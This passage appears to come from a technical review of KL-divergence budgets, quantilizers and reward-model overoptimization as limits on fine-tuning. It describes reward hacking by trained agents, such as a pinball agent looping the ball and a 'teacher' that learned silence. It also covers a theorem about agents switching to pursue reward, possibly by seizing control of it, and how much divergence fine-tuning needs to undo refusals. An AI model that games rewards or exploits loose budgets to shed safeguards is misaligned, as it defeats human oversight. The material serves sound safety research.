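The outcome has become 380,000 times more likely, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over all replies. The logarithm is only 12.8, and it applies only to the 38% of replies where the outcome occurs. The other replies have become less likely, which lowers the average slightly. The quantilizer makes every action it keeps exactly 100 times more likely, so the average is the same, but no single outcome can become more than 100 times more likely.

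The same cap limits harms nobody has defined. For any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI gives the examples of 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01, and notes that quantilization is the best strategy with this guarantee. It gets the most utility because it raises the probability of the best actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest.

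A company can get a similar cap without training the model by drawing 100 replies from the reference model and sending the one with the highest score. That reply can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 was, so harm becomes at most 100 times more likely. This takes 100 times the computation, and the result can't be better than the best of 100 ordinary replies.

Neither method would reliably preserve refusals in a model that complies 1% of the time. A limit of 100 times the starting rate would let the model comply every time, as would a KL budget of 4.6 nats. Quantilization improves on a KL budget only for outcomes that are very rare under the trusted distribution.

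The protection also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If it applies a 0.01-quantilizer to each of three consecutive decisions, a particular sequence can become a million times more likely. Ranking whole replies avoids this within a reply, but an agent can still spread a harmful plan over many replies. The weaknesses MIRI mentions include poor behavior in repeated games and situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

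*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It divides true performance into a proxy reward that the designer wrote down and an unwritten part that the designer also cares about. If the unwritten part can only lower performance, and lowers that of the trusted demonstrations by at most k points on average, then it lowers a quantilizer's by at most k/q points on average. If k and q are both 0.01, the average loss is at most one point.

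The guarantee no longer holds if the unwritten part can also add unlimited value. The demonstrations might then include terrible actions offset by wonderful ones, and the quantilizer could keep the terrible actions while discarding the wonderful ones.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, trained on human demonstrations, in three simple games with flawed proxy rewards. The systems trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in every game. In pinball, the system trapped the ball between two bumpers so that it bounced there indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only when controlling a hopping robot with q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments therefore support quantilization as an alternative to maximizing a bad proxy, but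 they give little evidence that it improves on imitating people.

### When the reference model only imitates someone trustworthy

Quantilizers and KL budgets both keep a system close to a starting distribution, and they are only as safe as that distribution. In a paper at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, Cohen and colleagues studied the case where the starting distribution is a model that has learned to imitate trustworthy people.

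Suppose the trusted people would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1% because the training data didn't quite rule it out. The people's divergence from the imitation is −ln 0.999, about 0.001 nats, so by that measure the imitation is nearly perfect. Reinforcement learning with a budget of 4.6 nats could raise the action's probability to 75%. The new model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it does something they never do.

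Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that two places close to a third are also close to each other. Two distributions can each have a tiny divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Imitation training makes this hard to avoid because it heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people do, but barely penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things they never do.

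The main theorem applies to an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that could describe how the trusted people act. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight, then updates the weights as it observes the people. No real computer could run this imitator, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

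Now suppose that an event E happens for the first time. For any target utility v below the best achievable, the theorem guarantees that there is a policy that exceeds v and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining period, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. A bit is about 0.69 nats.

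The proof adds a clause to each program the imitator considers, making it pursue utility if E has happened and otherwise continue as before. The clause makes the program at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the sum above, so the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot favor either one. When E happens, the imitator must still give a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a sudden switch to pursuing utility. By the −ln p rule, making that switch certain requires at most 0.69Δ nats of KL divergence.

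If Δ were 100 bits, a permanent switch would use at most 69 nats of the KL budget. Over a million tokens, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per token. The agent can also wait for an opportunity, because imitating the reference model until then uses none of the budget.

The theorem gives little reason to expect that more training data would make the imitator accurate enough to allow a larger budget. The amount of data does not appear in the bound. More data only means that the simplest events have already happened, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

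Their proof uses the passage of time as the event. Step T is always reached for the first time, and some enormous values of T, such as 10 to the power of 1,000, have very short descriptions. The largest budget that could rule out near-maximal reward therefore barely rises as training data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which in practice still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

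The theorem is a warning about budgets that cover a system's whole lifetime, but it proves only that a dangerous policy can exist within the budget, not that training would find it. It matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume this because a capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence such a policy needs, so if Δ is hundreds of bits, it doesn't show that a budget of one or two nats would fail.

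Real language models aren't ideal predictors either, and might give such a switch more or less probability than the theorem implies. An aligned model that a customer fine-tunes isn't a pure imitator of people, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though the −ln p rule still does.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

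The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token's divergence, but couldn't find a strength that worked. When the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty was too weak to matter, and a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a hard cap into the agent, which limited the total KL for the conversation but let the agent divide that budget among tokens in any way. They raised the cap gradually during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats.

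With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing in response, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small to make the agent reliably silent, but it used almost all of that budget to move toward silence.

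GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%, so the smaller budget limited the damage.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. They didn't measure this directly, because nobody can calculate how likely the people who wrote the training text were to give a particular response.

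The agent's first few empty responses used a large share of the KL budget. After that, the reference model also predicted more silence, so continuing it added little divergence. This is why total KL divergence matters more than the average per token. The researchers continued training with 512-token conversations and the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty responses became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. They should have become rarer if the per-token average had determined how strange the behavior seemed.

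A cap on average divergence per token becomes looser as a task gets longer. An average of 0.015 nats allows 4.5 nats in a 300-token reply but 1,500 nats in a 100,000-token agent run. A limit enforced separately at every token would be stricter, because the total allowance couldn't be concentrated in one sudden change. Under a limit of 0.015 nats at the first token, a 1% chance of a compliant opening could rise only to about 3%. The model could still change course gradually over many tokens.

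The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The silent teacher was also unhelpful rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. The experiment does show that a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats can leave an agent plenty of room to exploit a bad reward.

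### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues show that capping total variation distance, which limits how much probability can move between outcomes, is worse than capping KL divergence, even when the reference is the trusted person, and they don't recommend switching to this simpler measure. Under a total variation cap, an agent maximizing the proxy reward does best by moving probability only to the highest-scoring actions. An action that the person would never take could then become fairly common, whereas under any finite KL budget its probability stays at zero.

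They propose changing the reference model instead. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person, which restores the guarantee that imitation had broken.

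When the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that these requests become rare over time. No one yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale, so the proposal has no experimental support.

Even a perfect version of the plan might limit what a system can do. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. The commenter argued that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps toward it. Another participant replied that rewards also become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so imitation may not be fundamentally more limited.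 Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat better than human, but not the best possible.

People also disagree about what a KL penalty restrains in a language model. In the forum discussion *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences sounding natural and does little to regulate long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on its task. A cap on the divergence of the whole text does limit plans too. If a plan starts with a probability of one in a billion, making it certain takes 20.7 nats, however well the model words it. But a text of 2,000 tokens reaches that total at an average of about 0.01 nats per token. The suggestion is therefore reasonable for long texts with loose budgets, but wrong for a tight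 cap on the total.

### Rare replies with enormous scores

Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference model, a KL penalty can fail if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. What matters is how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise.

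When scores are heavy-tailed, fine-tuning can raise the average score by a fixed amount while keeping the KL divergence from the original model as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the original model's replies have a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. Fine-tuning that makes such replies 1% of the output raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Only one reply in 10^18 scores above a million, but making these one in 100,000 gives the same 15-point gain with a KL divergence of just 0.0003 nats. Higher thresholds reduce it further.

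When the tail is light, a small KL budget doesn't allow a large gain. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), a gain of 15 points requires at least 12 nats of KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds that average reward while staying under the limit. If the true value V is light-tailed, the average true value of such policies ends up no higher than the reference model's, however high their reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Despite the name, the theorem predicts a lack of improvement, not necessarily a disaster.

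They also consider keeping only replies whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold, much as a quantilizer with a very small q does. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including that the errors are independent of true value, heavy-tailed errors again return the average true value to its starting level. A quantilizer's limit on harm would still hold, but it would no longer be useful.

When errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail if the errors are not independent. For example, a reward model might make errors only on mediocre replies and badly overrate some of them. Selecting the highest scores then mostly selects those overrated replies, so the average true value falls back to that of a mediocre reply, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

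Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find worse cases, since there are far too many possible strings to check.

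So heavy tails probably don't explain why training on today's reward models leads to overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that errors and true value are related, so that the replies a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. If they are right, a KL penalty helps only to the extent that it keeps the model away from those replies. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences succeeds.

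Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, and the 0-to-1 scores in refusal tests are already limited this way. But limiting the reward can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which has little reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward is the same for every loss beyond a certain size.

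## Experiments on what a fixed budget does as models grow

Model size doesn't appear in the theoretical limits on a KL budget. A larger model might still use the same budget differently, for instance by finding the flaws in a reward model sooner, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Two sizes with the same peak

The best-known early test is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

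They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence from the original model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 10 replies gives 1.4 nats, the best of 100 gives 3.6, and the best of 60,000, the most they tried, gives 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

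R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the early gains and β how strongly overoptimization pulls the reward down. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so it was safe to optimize against them for longer.

To test the effect of the size of the policy (the model being trained), Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both sizes, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how much the policy exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. A KL cap chosen on the smaller model would therefore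 have suited the larger one.

A cap on steps would have worked differently. Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled it. After the same number of steps, the larger model had diverged less than the smaller one.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the reward, while others are so targeted that they could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget. The matching peaks are therefore evidence about ordinary reward training, and someone who uses the whole budget on one harmful behavior could get a very different result.

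The experiment also compared only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

### Later tests with other models

Half of the result has held up at much larger sizes. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mainly on reasoning tasks, and found that larger policies gained less from a reward model of fixed size. They compared performance after training, so their results don't show whether performance peaked at the same KL divergence for each size.

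Evidence on the other half is mixed. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimization and two related methods, each at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. At the same penalty strength, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model and got worse almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with one of the three methods it showed little or none. So the KL budget set by a fixed penalty strength varied with model size, and here the penalty restrained the larger models better.

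The same experiments revealed a drawback of small budgets. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a summary predicted the change in its probability. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models, and in models of every size when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features of the training data. Limiting how much a model can change may therefore make the change superficial.

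Overoptimization doesn't always vary smoothly with model size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards variety in a model's replies instead of closeness to a reference model. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model severely overoptimized at KL divergences that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached without immediate collapse. A KL cap chosen by testing only the smallest and largest models would have been too loose for the middle one.

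The most recent comparison found that larger policies can start to lose quality after fewer training steps. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge chose between pairs of each policy's stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge measured quality. When the smaller judge reasoned before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality but peaked around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. When the smaller judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher quality across the whole range of sizes.

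So whether a step cap becomes looser as policies grow can depend on the judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though their experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment compared peaks by step, not by KL, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result.

Their results also show that tight limits can reduce quality. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised peak quality from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, while the logged KL rose from about 0.06 to 0.89. However, a learned judge scored the quality, and high scores don't guarantee variety. In one run that scored well, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line.

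### How much KL the preference data supports

The quality of the reward model may matter more than the size of the policy in setting a safe KL budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL budget in nats, M the number of human comparisons, p the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true reward among replies. The limit on the gain grows with the square root of K until K reaches a level set by the data. Raising the budget further doesn't raise the limit, but it does leave more room for overoptimization.

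If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a million support about 9.9, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats. The formula doesn't include policy size, although σ could differ between models. Aouad and colleagues' experiments with several proxy sizes closely fit square-root-of-log growth with the amount of data, but they used a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so this part of the theory still needs testing across policy sizes.

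### Larger models lose less safety in math training

All these experiments trained models toward a flawed reward. Harmless fine-tuning poses a different risk, since it damages refusals only as a side effect.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured this damage against KL divergence. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, the same safety training, then fine-tuned each on grade-school math. They varied the learning rate, used LoRA in some runs and not others, and trained for one or two passes through the data. Safety scores fell as per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, but at a given KL, larger models generally kept higher scores. Their advantage therefore can't be explained just by larger models changing less during fine-tuning.

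General helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models at a per-token KL of about 0.3 nats. Over a 300-token reply, that adds up to 90 nats, roughly 20 times what it takes to reverse a refusal. The models could stay fairly safe at that divergence only because math training mostly changed behavior other than refusal. A KL cap loose enough for ordinary fine-tuning would therefore not stop an attacker.

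### Training a model to withstand small changes

Sabbaghi and colleagues also propose a remedy that a developer can apply before releasing a model. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the model itself. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization or FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward among all the models within a KL distance ρ of it:

max over π of [ min over Q of E_Q[r] ], where D(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

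Here π is the model in training, Q is any model that later fine-tuning might produce from it, and E_Q[r] is Q's average reward. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The most damaging Q multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(−r/λ), the reverse of the exp(r/β) rule for ideal training. For a chosen λ, the problem reduces to maximizing

−λ · ln E_π[ exp(−r/λ) ]

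This gives extra weight to the model's worst replies. If a safe reply scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and λ is 0.2 (the value used for safety training), cutting harmful replies from 1% to 0.1% raises the average reward by only 0.009, but it raises the FRPO objective from 0.82 to 0.97. FRPO therefore creates a much stronger incentive than ordinary training to remove the last few harmful replies. This fits the −ln p rule, under which rarer outcomes take more KL to bring back.

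The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B this way on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on everyday instructions or math, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than models that had received ordinary GRPO safety training. The advantage held for Mistral across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and LoRA setting. The FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the math problems and the GRPO version 55.5%, so the advantage didn't come from learning less.

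The method can protect other abilities too. Two versions of a Qwen math model, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, each scored 73.0% on a set of competition problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO version fell to 42.3% and the FRPO version to 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal.

FRPO's worst-case guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuning that Sabbaghi and colleagues tested. Its limit ρ applies to a whole reply, but they chose λ using per-token divergences of 0.02 to 0.3 nats, and the total over a long reply can be hundreds of times larger. Their main safety tests used harmless data, and they applied FRPO only to models of about 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether it would slow an attacker who trains on harmful replies or whether its benefit grows with model size.

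FRPO also preserved safety better when the researchers let the model move further from its starting point during safety training. A developer with a very small KL budget might therefore not be able to make a model's safety durable.

### A small KL divergence under the wrong prompt

Trainers usually log KL divergence on their own training prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little this can guarantee. The researchers tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer using GRPO with a KL penalty. Every training request came with a system prompt telling the model to refuse dangerous requests. They removed that prompt for testing because people who download a model can't be relied on to include it.

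The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats, but this was an average per token. Replies ran to roughly 770 tokens, so the total per reply could have been near 1.5 nats. Under Pinsker's inequality, a total of that size allows the unsafe rate to change by more than 85 percentage points, whereas a total of 0.0019 nats would limit the change to about 3. Even the total would apply only to replies written under the safety prompt. Latif and colleagues explain that limiting the change in ordinary chat requires measuring the divergence there.

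The unsafe rate barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. The experiment therefore shows that a guarantee is missing, but it doesn't show hidden damage to safety. Accuracy on 200 math problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, partly because the model more often failed to finish its answer. This drop was of borderline statistical significance.

Latif and colleagues had more success with another kind of budget. They try random changes to the weights, move toward the ones that score well, and at each step pull the weights slightly back toward their starting values. The unsafe rate was 9.9%, compared with 13.8% without the pull. A limit on the weights doesn't depend on which prompts the trainer uses, but no one knows how to convert a distance in weights into a limit on unsafe replies. The results come from one 3-billion-parameter model and one training run per method, and the GRPO run used different data,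 so they don't establish which method is better.

A model's safety can change without any training. When Latif and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase could be due to chance. A cap on fine-tuning can't prevent this, because the weights are the same in both modes.

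### Two arguments, tested by unit

Stronger base models may need less training to become useful and also be harmed more by each example or step. The balance between these effects depends on the unit in which the training budget is measured.

| Budget counted in | Useful training as models grow | Harmful training as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fewer needed for a given result | The same number usually does somewhat more harm |
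| Gradient steps | Often fewer needed | Usually more harm for the same number, but exploiting a reward model gives mixed results |
| Trained parameters | Fewer needed for math in one model family | Unknown |
| KL divergence | Less needed if the model already succeeds more often | More needed if the model refuses more reliably |

A fixed cap on examples probably becomes less restrictive as models grow, judging by Bowen and colleagues' poisoning experiments. But the trend they found was moderate and Gemma 2 was an exception, so it can't be used to calculate how much to lower the cap for larger models.

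The evidence on trained parameters is only suggestive, because it comes from math training. If undoing refusals follows the same trend, a fixed cap on trained parameters also becomes less restrictive as models grow. A fixed LoRA rank becomes less restrictive simply because the same rank gives a larger model more trained parameters.

Moving from one probability to another takes the same KL divergence at every model size, but the starting probability can differ. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 10% of the time and a strong one 50%. Making success certain takes 2.3 nats for the weak model and 0.7 for the strong one. The strong model can reach the same goal on a smaller budget, which supports the optimistic argument.

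The more reliably a model refuses, the more KL divergence it takes to undo its refusals. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model fulfilled 74% of dangerous biology requests before any tampering, and the largest fulfilled 21%. Making them fulfill every request would take an average KL divergence of at least 0.3 nats for the smallest and 1.6 for the largest. Better safety training therefore increases the KL divergence an attack needs, but larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, don't always have better safety training.

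KL divergence also doesn't measure how harmful a compliant answer is. A weak answer to a dangerous question and an expert one can require the same number of nats, so a fixed KL budget may allow more serious harm from a more knowledgeable model even if the chance of compliance stays the same.

### Harmless and harmful data may scale differently

Larger models kept more of their safety when Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on math, but picked up harmful behavior faster when Bowen and colleagues trained on poisoned data. A plausible reason is that harmless training changes refusals only as a side effect, and a larger model may be able to learn a task while changing them less. Harmful training teaches compliance directly, so a model that learns more efficiently loses its refusals faster.

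Some of the contrast may instead come from the different units the two studies used. Bowen and colleagues held examples and steps fixed, while Sabbaghi and colleagues compared models by KL. Larger models could learn more harmful behavior from each example and still lose no more safety per nat of KL. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to fine-tune several sizes of model from one family on both kinds of data and record examples, steps and KL on harmful requests.

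Harmless data can also weaken refusals in very large models. Training on 50 safe replies undid many of the 405-billion-parameter Llama's refusals. This drop may be much larger than the one after math training because math training affects refusals unusually little, or because the models' safety training differed.

### Whether developers still use a KL penalty

Developers increasingly don't enforce a KL budget, even though researchers measure it. Some recent tool-use recipes omit the KL penalty, and Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models dropped it to help the models learn. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 don't even include a reference model.

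One reason is that a program that checks a math answer is much harder to fool than a reward model, so there is less overoptimization for a penalty to prevent. While developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues also found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. The open-source training program open-instruct still includes a fixed penalty of 0.05.

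Developers now worry more about another kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates replies and the copy that learns from them. In large training runs, the two can differ slightly, and over long tasks these differences build up and destabilize training. In TMax, the instability grew once the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This limits the size of each update but not the total change, so many small updates can still move a model far from where it started.

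Reinforcement learning may limit how far a model moves from its starting point, even without a penalty for moving. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, training on a model's own replies favors solutions with the least KL divergence from the starting model. This limits only changes that the reward doesn't require, so it wouldn't preserve refusals if the reward favored harmful replies. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this tendency and can move the model arbitrarily far from the original.
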